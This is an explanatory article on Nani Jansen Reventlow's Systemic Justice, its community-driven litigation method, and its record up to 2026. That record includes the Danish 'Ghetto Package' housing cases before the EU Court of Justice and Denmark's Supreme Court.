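# Systemic Justice and community-driven litigation: Nani Jansen Reventlow's organisation, its method and its record

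## Why did Nani Jansen Reventlow found Systemic Justice?

Systemic Justice is a non-profit organisation that helps groups facing racial, social and economic injustice in Europe to use the courts. The Dutch human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow founded it with Jonathan McCully and Andreas Reventlow, registered it in the Netherlands in late 2021 and led it until 2025. It practises what it calls community-driven litigation, in which the affected group sets the goals and strategy of a case and lawyers do the legal work that follows from them. Jansen Reventlow thinks most lawyers who go to court for a cause set the goals and strategy themselves, and she founded the organisation in response. The account of how she came to this view comes mainly from her and Systemic Justice.

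### Strategic litigation and who controls it

Strategic litigation means bringing a case to change law, policy or practice beyond the dispute between the parties. Litigation over same-sex marriage in the United States is a familiar example. In 1972, in Baker v. Nelson, the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal of two Minnesota men who wanted a marriage licence. In 2015, in Obergefell v. Hodges, it ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. The campaigners behind the case had intended the ruling to reach far beyond the couples who sued.

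In an ordinary lawsuit, the client pays the lawyer and sets the goal. Strategic cases often have no paying client. Instead, a lawyer or campaigning organisation picks the legal question, finds a plaintiff whose circumstances raise it, and covers the cost with donations, foundation grants or unpaid ("pro bono") work.

The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), which Jansen Reventlow founded and ran before Systemic Justice, illustrates how litigation funding moves. The Ford Foundation gave DFF $50,000 in 2019 (*General support to the Grant Digital Freedom Fund for advancing strategic litigation*) and another $130,000 for the two years from March 2020 (*General support for advancing strategic litigation on digital rights in Europe*). DFF passed the money it raised on to people with cases to bring. The people a case was about could be last in that chain, or left out of it.

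### From defending journalists to funding cases

Jansen Reventlow grew up in Amsterdam, the daughter of a white Dutch mother and a Black Malian father. In her essay collection *Radicale rechtvaardigheid* (2024), she describes working for four years and two months at a law firm where racism and sexism were part of the culture. She then joined a non-profit and defended journalists and bloggers in more than fifty jurisdictions over five years. According to her website, she has led or advised on cases before the UN Human Rights Committee and the regional human rights courts of Europe and Africa, among other bodies.

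During a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2016–2017, before she had an organisation of her own, Jansen Reventlow developed Catalysts for Collaboration, a collection of case studies and good practices. It encouraged digital rights activists (working on privacy, surveillance, free expression and automated decisions) to work with others and to make litigation part of their wider campaigns.

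DFF opened in Berlin in October 2017. People already in the field had the idea of putting more effort into digital rights litigation, according to an interview with Jansen Reventlow in Legal Dialogue. In *A Farewell to DFF from its Founding Director*, Jansen Reventlow (2021) recalled telling the first board meeting that autumn that she would stay for only five years. She therefore planned from the start to leave around 2022, and the events of 2019 to 2021 explain what she chose to build next.

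### "Whose case is it?"

Systemic Justice's *Our history* traces the organisation's origin to a 2019 online thread in which people were celebrating a successful case that DFF had supported. Jansen Reventlow noticed that the community organisation whose decades of organising had prepared the ground for the case got little more than a brief mention. "Wait, whose case is it?" she asked. Systemic Justice names neither the case nor the community organisation, so an outsider can't check how the credit was shared.

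Jansen Reventlow herself has given a somewhat different account. In a 2023 keynote to the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, she said that reading lawyers' applications for DFF money gave her the "final push". The two accounts are broadly compatible, but the applications are better evidence than a thread showing who was thanked, because they show how lawyers planned their cases before the outcome was known.

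Over the same period she was trying to "decolonise" the digital rights field, which means finding and undoing the power structures that colonial rule left behind in institutions and habits of thought. In *Decolonising Digital Rights*, a speech from October 2020, Jansen Reventlow (2020) argued that the structures underlying centuries of exploitation survive, including in technology. She said she did not know how to decolonise technology or digital rights, but could describe an attempt to start the process.

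In *Radicale rechtvaardigheid*, Jansen Reventlow recalls that debates on the EU's data protection law were full of white, straight, non-disabled men, and that people talked a great deal about diversity but did not act on it. Groups working against racism and for social and economic justice repeatedly told her and her colleagues that they wanted to work on digital rights, but either could not get into the discussions or got in and could not find out how to influence anything.

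DFF worked on the effort with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaigning organisations. Their joint post, EDRi's *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (2021), called for better representation but put more emphasis on undoing the power structures that kept the field from protecting everybody. It dates the work from 2019, while Meyer and Chander's *Decolonising Digital Rights* says people at DFF and EDRi recognised the problem in 2020, so the start was probably gradual. Sarah Chander, who worked on the process at EDRi, confirmed in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* that Jansen Reventlow had initiated it. Thirty participants later designed a programme for the field, and according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Decolonising Digital Rights*, a new entity called Weaving Liberation, hosted by DFF, started in 2024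 to carry it out.

The process also led Jansen Reventlow (2021) to ask, in *Decolonising the Field, Decolonising Ourselves*, whether DFF, as a funder, was able to support the digital rights field it was aiming for, one intertwined with racial, social, economic and environmental justice. She was well into planning something else by then.

### A document named after a bar

In early 2020 she and McCully, then DFF's legal adviser, were having drinks in a Berlin bar called Victoria. They had been talking for some time about how lawyers treat the communities they work with, and they began to ask what a different kind of organisation would look like. Later that year she started an online document called "Bar Victoria", which she, McCully and Andreas Reventlow used to work out the new organisation's purpose, approach and scope.

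The organisation was meant to support movements on their own terms and let them lead, through non-extractive partnerships. In this usage, legal work is extractive when it uses a community's experience for the lawyer's ends and gives little back. Through 2021, Jansen Reventlow tested the idea with activists, potential partners and litigators, including the Dutch Public Interest Litigation Project. Through these conversations, the founders became convinced that the organisation also had to apply this principle internally, or it would reproduce the hierarchies it objected to. Her own experience may have supported this conclusion. In the book, she writes that founding an organisation had not ended the racism she met at work.

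Over a weekend in late 2021 the three settled on founding values, before they had any programmes. Systemic Justice's *Strategic plan, 2022-2026* (2025) defines them as follows:

- Anti-oppression means challenging racism, sexism, ableism and other forms of domination by confronting the systems and institutions that sustain them.
- Intersectionality means attending to how a person's characteristics (race, class, gender, disability and so on) combine to produce different kinds of discrimination.
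- Justice means giving everyone an equal opportunity to enforce their rights, obtain remedies and reparations, and push for change before the courts.

That definition of justice is mostly about access to courts. The one Jansen Reventlow read out in her keynote is broader and more critical of the law. In this broader definition, justice lies beyond legal frameworks altogether, and a legal win can never simply count as justice, since laws have authorised slavery and segregation. If justice means access, a community that gets a fair hearing has gained much of what it came for, but under the broader definition it could win its case and still gain very little.

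By the end of the year, Systemic Justice was legally a *stichting*, a Dutch non-profit foundation. It describes itself as the first Black-founded organisation in Europe, with a majority of Black people and people of colour, to take a community-driven and intersectional approach to strategic litigation. This claim has so many qualifiers that it would be hard to test.

### The wider view in "Radical Justice"

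The broader idea of justice recurs throughout the book, which came out in Dutch in October 2024. Systemic Justice's history dates the English edition to 2025, but the Asser Institute's *[New podcast] Strategic litigation* (2025), from a Dutch legal research institute, still listed it for pre-order in December 2025. Nani Jansen Reventlow's website and the bookshop Burning Books, which sells it as *Radical Justice* (2026), both give March 2026.

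Its nine essays go beyond the courtroom to hero worship in activism, climate justice, free expression and repair. One is about the "perfect plaintiff", the spotless claimant whom lawyers look for to front a test case. Another is about using litigation to change the system, and takes its title from the writer Audre Lorde's warning that "the master's tools" will never dismantle the master's house. That is an awkward subject for a litigator who calls the legal system elitist and built to serve the powerful. Her response, at least in the keynote, is that the law is one tool among many and that lawyers should stop thinking of themselves as the heroes.

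Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Burning Books prints only praise under "Reviews", of the kind publishers collect before publication, and this doesn't show how well the argument stands up to a sceptical reader.

### How strong is the case against lawyer-led litigation?

Systemic Justice argues that a new organisation was needed because high fees and complicated procedures shut marginalised groups out of the courts. In its account, lawyers, who know how to use the courts, choose the issues and the strategy, and the resulting cases overlook the people worst affected. Systemic Justice makes this argument in a few sentences of its strategic plan, with hardly any supporting evidence, and most of the examples come from the keynote. Some steps of the argument are much better supported than others.

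Cost is the easiest barrier to document. The book's endnotes, which the Dutch broadcaster VPRO put online as *Radicale rechtvaardigheid: de noten*, cite a 2023 statement by the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, that a decade of cuts had left legal aid "in tatters". One activist Systemic Justice surveyed called strategic litigation big, distant and out of reach for most grassroots collectives. But plaintiffs in strategic cases often pay nothing for representation, though in many countries they have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. DFF existed to fund such cases. High fees explain why small groups rarely sue on their own, and why those that do get to court depend on somebody else's priorities. The Ford Foundation's money was for digital rights, so a tenants' group with no digital angle would have had little to ask DFF for, however good its case.

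Jansen Reventlow bases her claim that lawyers set the agenda on what she saw and heard. DFF received a proposal to challenge an immigration law, but the proposal mentioned no migrants, asylum seekers or organisations working with them. When DFF asked about such gaps, applicants replied that the legal strategy came first and that conversations with possible plaintiffs could wait. An activist told her about a well-known litigator who came uninvited to a group resisting police violence against Black youth. The litigator wanted a plaintiff with a perfect record, from a community the police watched constantly, and had not considered what suing the police might mean for a young person living there. Several activists objected to lawyers treating a ban on head coverings purely as a matter of religion, because the activists saw racism in it too.

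These examples are anecdotes, mostly second-hand and all from Jansen Reventlow. They are still telling, because a funder who reads applications sees things that few others do. But she gives no figure for how many of DFF's applicants worked this way, so her statement that "law first" lawyering prevails in Europe is an informed impression.

Lawyers also have a better reason than vanity to be cautious, because a lost case can bind people who had no part in it. Jansen Reventlow argues that losses can help a campaign by rallying support and exposing the courts, and she counts same-sex marriage among her examples. The marriage campaign did recover from its loss in Baker v. Nelson and eventually won, which partly supports her. But the 1972 order stood for more than forty years, and as late as 2014 a federal appeals court relied on it to uphold state bans on same-sex marriage. She agrees that lawyers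 must consider the effect on others, and says she is not urging anyone to rush into court and set bad precedent, but she objects to letting the fear of losing decide everything.

That leaves the claim that cases miss the needs of the worst affected, for which the strategic plan gives two examples. The first is climate litigation. Cases against governments have pushed states to cut emissions, Systemic Justice writes, but do not address the needs of marginalised groups. One can see the point. A national emissions target can be met while the dirtiest air stays over the same neighbourhoods, and the book's notes cite research from Britain and Germany, and on Roma communities in central and eastern Europe, about who lives with the worst pollution. Such research establishes that the harm is unequal. It doesn't establish that the lawsuits ignore the inequality, and the same notes list several proceedings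 that plainly didn't:

- The mother of Ella Kissi-Debrah, a Black girl in London, obtained a coroner's finding in 2020 that air pollution had contributed to her daughter's death, and later sued the government.
- An Austrian man with multiple sclerosis, whose symptoms worsen in the heat, took his country to the European Court of Human Rights over its climate policy.
- Kenya's Ogiek people won reparations from the African Court in 2022.

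So the plan's sentence is too sweeping. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the best-known climate cases are about national targets and seldom about who suffers most.

The plan reports a criticism that the marriage equality movement privileged whiteness and pushed aside relationships that don't look like marriage. The dispute is partly about values. Public support for same-sex marriage in the United States had reached 71% by 2023, according to a Gallup poll in the book's notes, and Black and poor couples have the same right to marry as anyone else. But this doesn't help people whose families aren't based on a couple, or whose most pressing problem is housing or the police. Whether the movement chose wrongly depends on what else it could have won with the same effort, which neither the plan nor the keynote discusses.

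Systemic Justice has more systematic evidence from a 2022 consultation, in which it compared community groups' priorities with the cases already reaching the courts and found a mismatch. That does not show that lawyers caused the mismatch. Courts hear claims that the law recognises, from people it allows to sue, and the remedies they grant are mostly orders, declarations and money. Jansen Reventlow admits that they may be unable to grant the apologies, returned land or health services that communities ask for. She thinks lawyers should ask anyway, because nothing changes until somebody pushes for it. A group that runs its own case will face the same limits, so the law may be responsible for some of what she blames on lawyers.

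## How does community-driven litigation work?

In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Nani Jansen Reventlow, the Founder of Systemic Justice*, Jansen Reventlow distinguished community-driven litigation from a milder practice in which lawyers consult communities or "centre" them but still decide the strategy themselves. Systemic Justice calls this "community-centred" litigation.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Suppose a city plans to build a waste incinerator next to a housing estate where most of the tenants are Roma.

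| Decision | Lawyers lead | Community-centred | Community-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Lawyers notice that the city skipped a step in its environmental assessment and build the case on that. | After meeting the tenants, lawyers add a discrimination argument. | Tenants hear the options and choose discrimination, because it is what they object to, although the lawyers think it harder to win. |
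| Claimant | Lawyers find a mother with a spotless record whose son has asthma. | Lawyers choose among people the tenants suggest. | The tenants' association and several families decide to sue together. |
| Remedy | Lawyers ask the court to cancel the permit. | Lawyers also ask for air monitoring, which tenants had mentioned. | Tenants want the permit cancelled, the air monitored and their damp flats repaired. Lawyers work out which of these a court can order. |
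| Settlement (the city offers better filters) | Lawyers urge the mother to refuse, because they want a precedent. | Lawyers ask what the tenants think, then advise the claimant. | Tenants discuss the offer and vote. |

In all three versions the claimant formally decides whether to settle, since lawyers can't settle without a client's consent. The versions differ in whose aims shape the advice she gets. In the community-driven version, the tenants may also decide not to sue and spend the year on the council elections instead.

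The lawyer-led column describes real practice. In the early cases that shaped EU law, lawyers scouted for individual applicants or used people with close ties to the small circle of EU lawyers (Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon 2024, *Strategic Litigation in EU Law*). The other two columns are harder to tell apart in practice, because an outsider can't easily distinguish a group that accepts its lawyers' advice on every point from one whose lawyers made the decisions.

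### How Systemic Justice chose its subjects

In 2022, before it took on any cases, Systemic Justice asked community groups what it should work on. According to Systemic Justice, the researcher Patrick Williams and his team helped it to do the following:

- map more than 1,000 community groups across Europe
- survey about 100 groups, in six languages
- talk one-to-one with about 100 activists and organisers
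- hold six roundtables, with 83 people from 33 countries, on climate justice, anti-racism, social protection, policing, access to justice and free movement
- run two workshops in which roundtable participants could challenge the draft conclusions

The results appeared that year in Systemic Justice's *Surfacing Systemic (In)justices*. The organisation chose climate justice and social protection (access to housing, healthcare, benefits and other essential services) because communities considered them urgent and little strategic litigation on them took an intersectional approach. It found hardly any organised effort to challenge the way governments deny social protection to people such as asylum seekers, Roma and sex workers. There were many climate cases, but in its view they lacked an intersectional approach.

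The second criterion, whether lawyers neglected a theme, probably mattered more than urgency in narrowing the six themes to two, because participants described grave harms under other themes too, including deaths in police custody. The communities said what was urgent, but Systemic Justice itself analysed existing cases to see which themes lawyers neglected, so it had a large say in the final choice.

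### From the first workshop to filing

Systemic Justice starts its work with a group by holding an introductory workshop, which it considers a necessary first step, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Participants first describe the change they want, then discuss what strategic litigation is and how earlier campaigns used the courts. Staff adapt the format to the group. For one working on inclusive education, they spread the workshop over several months, with sign language interpretation and easy-read materials.

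The Community Toolkit for Change covers similar material for people working on their own. Systemic Justice published it in 2023, after groups repeatedly asked for guidance written for communities rather than lawyers. Its "Guide for legal action" explains the parts of a strategic case using past and present examples, and staff recorded an audio version. The toolkit is free and available in eight languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Somali. Systemic Justice also plans to hold regular drop-in calls, where staff would answer questions and help groups find support elsewhere for problems outside the organisation's scope.

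If a group is interested in a partnership, it discusses three questions with Systemic Justice. In the strategic plan's March 2025 version they are, in substance:

1. What is the bigger change the community wants?
2. Does the community want to use litigation to support its campaign for that change, and is it prepared to?
3. Which shorter-term steps would lead there, and how could they become legal actions?

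An earlier version of the second question asked whether litigation could make "a positive contribution" to the campaign. The newer wording is better because a lawsuit might well help a campaign whose members have no time for it or can't risk the publicity, and the answer to the old question would still have been yes.

If both sides want to continue, they design a "litigation readiness journey" for that group. The first stage is five to six workshops and strategy sessions to map issues, targets and allies. On the imaginary estate, the tenants would have to work out whether their target was the city, the company running the incinerator or the national regulator, and whether local doctors or the next estate would back them.

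The partners then draw up a litigation strategy together. Under the plan, the community sets goals and priorities and makes tactical decisions. It also helps shape the legal arguments, a task most lawyers would consider their own. Systemic Justice does the legal work and coordinates any other legal help the case needs.

Evidence comes from the community's own experience and from research, which Systemic Justice aims to carry out without exploiting the people who share their stories. Testimony is seldom enough by itself. To show that a neutral-looking rule discriminates, a claimant usually needs figures proving that it disadvantages one group more than others. By 2025 the organisation thought it had done enough general research to confirm its direction, and it turned to preparing particular groups.

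The last step is to file the case, if the group still wants to. Systemic Justice has described this part of the method in much less detail than the workshops. In its report on 2025, it listed publishing "elements" of its litigation methodology as a task for 2026. An outsider would want to know, for instance, how a group records its decisions and what happens if half its members leave during a six-year case.

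### Why so much preparation?

Systemic Justice, which calls itself "the movements' law firm", says it spends so much time on workshops because very few of the groups it wants to work with go to court. In 2023 it expanded its map to 2,785 groups. About 12% of them used the law to tackle injustice, according to its *Revisiting Systemic (In)justices*, launched in June 2024.

The 12% figure is only a rough guide. The report's text says that 12% of the groups reported using the law, but its chart lists strategic litigation among their goals and ambitions, next to advocacy (70%) and social change (46%). A group can have litigation as a goal for years without suing anyone, so the share with any experience of court may be lower. Just over half of the mapped groups work nationally or across borders, and small local groups, which have the least money and staff, may well sue less often than the average.

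Activists gave the researchers several reasons for staying away from the courts. Many were volunteers with no time to spare, and some knew little about strategic litigation. Others knew about it but distrusted it. One called the law "geared up in the interest of capitalism", and a lawyer among them said that a courtroom is never neutral. Some groups had won in court, but then saw large companies pay their fines and ignore the ruling.

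Workshops can supply knowledge, and they may reduce distrust if the staff are honest about what courts can't do. But they can't make companies comply with court rulings or give volunteers more free time. In the 2022 survey, an "overwhelming majority" of respondents said they were willing to work in partnership on legal cases. Systemic Justice takes the gap between this willingness and groups' actual use of litigation as a sign that they lack knowledge and resources. That is plausible, but the survey was distributed through the organisation's own networks, and respondents could say they were willing without committing to anything.

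The results are also hard to judge. If a group goes through the workshops, understands its options and decides not to sue, the method has arguably worked, but a count of lawsuits would not include that outcome.

### Spreading the method among lawyers

A small organisation can handle only a few cases, so Systemic Justice also tries to change how other lawyers work. In 2022 it launched the Community of Practice, a network of litigators and litigating organisations. Sixteen litigators came to the first meeting, in Vexin, France. Their organisations work on issues including climate, migration, Roma rights and digital rights. The members write their own agreement and agenda, and Systemic Justice acts as facilitator.

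At a retreat in Montenegro in July 2025, members planned a year of monthly online sessions. They wanted to work out how to build community-centred practice into their organisations, how their own habits reproduce the harms they object to, and what to do about it. They were also concerned about how to work this way with funders. These plans and discussions don't yet show that members run their cases differently.

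The network's agreed objective is to promote "community-centred lawyering", the practice that Systemic Justice says it goes beyond. The strategic plan sets a more ambitious goal, which is for models of community-driven litigation to become the norm among Europe's social justice litigators. The network's softer objective may be realistic, because a lawyer in an established organisation can start consulting people right away but probably can't give them control of its strategy.

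### American relatives and the claim to be first

Systemic Justice says it draws on community lawyering and movement lawyering, which both have a long history in the United States. Community lawyers help people solve problems that those people have identified themselves, and try to leave behind local leaders and institutions that can continue the work. California Rural Legal Assistance, which has worked with marginalised communities for nearly sixty years, gives roughly this definition in its *2025-2027 Strategic Plan Overview* (2024). Movement lawyers take direction from organised campaigns.

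Legal empowerment, a related approach, aims to help people understand, use and shape the law themselves. Justice Power's *Community-Driven Litigation*, which uses the same term as Systemic Justice, gathers examples from US immigration work. At Beyond Legal Aid, one of the organisations it describes, community partners run the programmes and decide their direction. Another, Just Futures Law, lets its partners set the demands, though with "significant input" from its own team.

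Systemic Justice has taken an existing idea to a region with dozens of legal systems and languages, and it claims to be the first only in that region. In its *What we do*, the claim also depends on who founded the organisation and who works there.

Without those two conditions, it would be much harder to defend. There are several neighbours in Britain alone:

- From 2017, the Public Law Project worked with the Lankelly Chase Foundation to train and support frontline groups in fields such as welfare benefits and domestic abuse, as Kinghan and Vanhala (2026), in *Collaborative legal approaches for systemic change*, describe.
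- Three English law centres spent three years developing strategic partnerships, according to Chilinţan (2026), in *How Law Centres are achieving systemic change through strategic partnerships*.
- Civil society groups have gone to law over racial injustice for decades, and the Baring Foundation's *Pursuit of racial justice through legal action* follows their work from 1990.

The Public Law Project may not count as a true predecessor, because its lawyers helped groups to spot legal issues, which sounds closer to the community-centred model. But Systemic Justice does have peers. Its head of legal, Susheela Math, is a speaker at the Public Law Project's *Collaborative legal approaches for social change*, a webinar about lawyers and community organisations working together. This does not refute the full claim, but "first in Europe" is misleading on its own.

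### Who speaks for a divided community?

Derrick Bell, a Harvard law professor who had worked on school desegregation for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund in the 1960s, gave the classic warning about lawyers and the movements they serve. In *Serving Two Masters* (1976), he argued that civil rights lawyers were still fighting for racial balance in schools when many Black parents cared more about how well the schools taught their children.

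In Boston in 1975, Black community groups wanted better schools and less busing of their children into the poorest and most violent white districts. The NAACP's lawyers listened respectfully, said that precedent left them little discretion, and proposed far more busing than the court eventually approved. Community-driven litigation seems to prevent lawyers from overriding a community's priorities in this way. If the groups had been in charge, the plan would have reflected their priorities, or at least the lawyers would have had to persuade them to change their minds.

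Atlanta is a harder case because the community was divided, so letting it decide would not have settled which side a lawyer should take. By 1974 the city's school district was 82% Black, and lawyers for the local NAACP branch had agreed to only limited desegregation of pupils in return for senior jobs, including a Black superintendent. Several thousand members of the group they represented signed petitions supporting the deal. The national NAACP removed the branch president, and Legal Defense Fund lawyers appealed on behalf of local Black residents who opposed it.

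Systemic Justice works with organised groups, builds trust over years and lets the people most affected lead. That helps, but when it chooses a partner it also chooses which part of a community gets a lawyer. People who disagree with that partner may not find one, as Bell noted about parents who put the quality of teaching first. The staff have at least thought about this danger. Their shared book for 2022 was Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Elite Capture*, about how power becomes concentrated in progressive movements.

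Scott Cummings, a law professor at UCLA, offers a different reply in *Rethinking the Foundational Critiques of Lawyers in Social Movements* (2017). He argues that people who campaign outside the courts face problems parallel to those of lawyers, which weakens criticism aimed only at lawyers. This defends lawyers, but it also raises a difficulty for Systemic Justice, because the head of a tenants' association can lose touch with the tenants too. Handing control to community leaders improves matters only if members can question and replace them, and a lawyer can reasonably ask how a group reached its decision before acting on it.

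### The lawyer's two masters

Even a united group can want something different from the person whose name is on the claim. In 1956 Virginia passed a law against organisations that found clients for lawsuits in which they had no stake, and used it against the NAACP. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in NAACP v. Button in 1963. Justice Harlan, dissenting, imagined a Black parent who would rather negotiate with the school board, or wait, than join a fight that might close the schools for years. The parent could withdraw, but Harlan doubted that a lawyer whom the NAACP paid and directed could advise that parent with undivided loyalty.

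One prominent scholar thought this argument was nearly absurd because Virginia was obviously trying to protect segregation. Bell did not dispute Virginia's motives, but thought Harlan had described the lawyers' practice correctly. Plaintiffs had little contact with their attorneys and often learned from the news that their case had begun.

Community-driven litigation addresses Bell's main complaint, that lawyers put their own ideals ahead of their clients' wishes, but it doesn't fully address Harlan's. Suppose the tenants' association votes to refuse the better filters, but the mother of the boy with asthma wants to accept them. Her lawyer must still advise her in her own interest, even if the association chose the lawyer.

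One solution is to make the group itself the client. The campaign partners of the Advancement Project, a US civil rights organisation, are usually also its plaintiffs. The Ford Foundation's *The Case for Democracy* says this makes the organisation accountable to them "by design". The Washington Lawyers' Committee also often represents organisers. In one of Just Futures Law's settlement negotiations, the plaintiffs led the discussion and asked government officials questions.

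Making the group the client works well when it has a claim of its own. When the case depends on what happened to one person, that person has to be a client as well. Her lawyer should tell her at the start that she is free to break with the group, though she may then need a different lawyer.

### Who may sue, and who pays for losing

A group can be the claimant only if it has standing, meaning the right to bring the case, and the rules on standing vary between courts. At the EU's Court of Justice, private parties who challenge an EU measure directly usually have to show that it affects them individually, which is very hard to do. The European Court of Human Rights has been more open to associations in climate cases. In 2024 it let a Swiss association of older women bring a claim but rejected the claims of four individual members. To sue on this basis, an association must be lawfully established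 and genuinely representative. A handful of neighbours without a constitution or a bank account may not qualify, although Systemic Justice believes that groups about that small know the most about the harm.

Money is the other obstacle. In England, anyone who loses a judicial review, a challenge to a public body's decision, usually has to pay the other side's costs. A court can cap them, but generally only in public interest cases, and only after it has given permission for the case. The Public Law Project's *Price tag* reports that 97% of the 36 practitioners surveyed saw the costs rules as an obstacle to justice, and more than three quarters had seen people give up arguable claims because of them. The sample is small, but it includes lawyers who act for defendants. The charity wants courts to be able to cap costs from the start of any judicial review.

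Until such rules change, preparation can only make the risk clear to a group before it commits. Systemic Justice receives free help from law firms, but that help doesn't cover the other side's costs if the group loses. In England, legal aid largely protects an individual claimant from those costs, but people who earn more than about £32,000 often don't qualify. So the safest claimant is often a person poor enough to get legal aid. A group could set out to sue in its own name, learn what losing would cost, and end up searching for a suitable individual, much as the lawyers did in the first column of the table.

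## What had Systemic Justice done by 2026, and had it gone to court?

By early December 2026, five years after it registered, Systemic Justice had not announced a court case of its own, or one that a community partner had filed with its help. In its *Annual Report 2024*, published in June 2025, it expected a feminist collective to file a first case during 2025. Its report on 2025, published a year later, mentioned no filing, and its plan for 2026 was to "build cases and file litigation as appropriate". Its online history, which runs to the summer of 2026, lists no filing either. A partner may have gone to court quietly, perhaps to protect the people involved, but the organisation would have good reason to publicise its first case.

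It has worked on one dispute that did reach the EU's highest court, over public housing in Denmark. Other people brought that case.

### The case that was due in 2025

The collective wants to challenge the production, distribution and sale of certain beauty products marketed to Black women and children. Systemic Justice says that studies over the past twenty years have linked these products to cancer, kidney failure, asthma, fertility problems and chemical burns, and that regulators do almost nothing about them. It does not name the collective or the products.

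Systemic Justice and the collective have been developing a litigation strategy since 2023. They mapped the legal options and chose a sequence of cases that seemed most likely to achieve the changes the collective wants. The order can matter because a first case might, for instance, force a regulator to release test results that a later claim against a manufacturer would need. In 2024 they gathered evidence and looked for lawyers the collective would like to work with, which suggests that outside lawyers would handle at least part of the case. For 2025, Systemic Justice reported only that the collaboration had continued.

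It has given no reason for the delay, but one possibility is the difficulty of proving what harmed an individual. A study can link a type of product to cancer across a population without proving that a particular brand harmed a particular woman, who may have used a dozen brands since childhood. A claim for damages would usually need that proof, though a claim that a regulator failed to act might need less.

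The choice of subject suggests that communities help set the agenda. Systemic Justice says the project falls under both of its themes, climate justice and social protection, because toxic chemicals are an environmental harm and the authorities protect Black people's health less well. That is a bit of a stretch, since most lawyers would call this product safety. But Systemic Justice would hardly be community-driven if it turned the collective away for not fitting its themes.

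Systemic Justice also changed its heading for this part of its work, from "launching" community-driven court cases in its report on 2024 to "co-developing" them in the next report.

### What Denmark's "Ghetto Package" does

Denmark adopted the housing laws known as the "Ghetto Package" in 2018. They single out public housing estates that do badly on measures such as unemployment, crime, education and income. If "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half of an estate's residents for five years, it becomes a "transformation area", which the law used to call a "hard ghetto".

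Such an area must reduce its public family housing to 40% by 1 January 2030, according to a case note from the Belgian university UCLouvain, *CJEU, 18 December 2025, Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab*. (Systemic Justice's report on 2024 understates the cut as "by 40%".) The owners can sell buildings, demolish them or convert the flats, and may end tenants' leases to do so. Municipalities must offer the tenants another home and cover the related costs. The package also allows courts to punish some crimes more harshly in listed areas and requires small children there to attend daycare, as the English-language news site The Local reported in 2022.

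The "non-Western" category covers every country outside the EU except Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few European states such as Norway and Switzerland. A Danish citizen born in Copenhagen can count as a "descendant" if neither parent was a Danish citizen born in Denmark. So two estates can have the same unemployment and crime, but only one has to give up most of its public housing, because of where its residents or their parents come from.

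### The residents' case and the EU ruling

Residents of Mjølnerparken, an estate in Copenhagen, sued the housing ministry in May 2020, arguing that the law discriminated against them by ethnic origin, which the EU's Race Equality Directive forbids in housing. The Open Society Justice Initiative, the legal arm of the Open Society Foundations, describes its support for them in *European Court Reaffirms Principles of EU Law* (2025). In June 2023 the High Court of Eastern Denmark (Østre Landsret, 2023) asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the directive. The referral also covered disputes from Ringparken, an estate in the town of Slagelse.

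The Court of Justice answered on 18 December 2025, in case C-417/23. Its ruling, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment*, sets out two ways in which such a law can break the directive:

- It discriminates directly if lawmakers based it on the ethnic origin of most residents, and if everyone in the targeted areas is treated less favourably than people in comparable areas below the 50% threshold.
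- It discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts people from certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage, and if it is out of proportion to the aim it pursues.

The judges left it to the Danish court to decide whether either description fits. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, includes some strong hints they gave it. A higher risk of losing one's lease can count as worse treatment. A category that covers many ethnic groups can still be inseparable from ethnicity, and lawmakers' preparatory documents can help show this. The Danish court should also ask whether the state is pursuing social cohesion consistently if it leaves alone equally poor estates with fewer immigrants. In its judgment, the Court called the loss of a home "a most extreme form of interference" with the right to respect for the home.

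The Court said that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to place someone in an ethnic group. This helps the Danish government, because the "non-Western" category is based only on those two facts. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court in the case, had gone further than the Court and concluded that the law discriminated directly, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026).

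The Open Society Foundations welcomed the ruling as a major victory for the residents. Systemic Justice called it "a step towards victory", which was more accurate, because the residents had not yet won anything that would stop an eviction.

### What Danish courts and politicians did next

Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on the same category on 23 November 2026, in a separate dispute over Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør. The housing association, Boliggården, had ended 91 leases to keep the estate from becoming a "hard ghetto". Evicted tenants sued it with support from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Larsen (2026) reported in *Principiel sag kan hive tæppet væk under ghettoloven*, for the left-wing newspaper Arbejderen. People who had lost their homes in Mjølnerparken watched the hearing.

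The tenants lost. The judges held that the "non-Western" criterion is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. They also held that even if Boliggården had meant to bring the share of "non-Western" residents down to half, that would not have been direct discrimination. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, told Reuters that the EU ruling gave Danish courts some leeway and they were making full use of it. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, said the court had looked more at the wording of the law than at how it worked in practice.

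The ruling on indirect discrimination is narrower than the court's own notice suggests. That notice, Højesteret's *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), states that using the criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. But according to the summary quoted in B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026), the judges lacked proof that these evictions put a particular ethnic group at a disadvantage. They also noted that the housing association had no information on nationality. Peter Iversen of the tenants' movement Almen Modstand told Larsen (2026), in *Almen Modstand*, that this puzzled him and that the court had failed in its duty to guarantee people's legal rights. A later claimant with figures on who was evicted might have a better chance of proving indirect discrimination.

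There was no sign of a final judgment in the Mjølnerparken case by early December 2026. The Supreme Court's view of the criterion will make direct discrimination hard to establish in that case. The residents can still argue that their situation differs, because Mjølnerparken was already a transformation area and the law required the cuts, whereas Boliggården acted to stay off the list.

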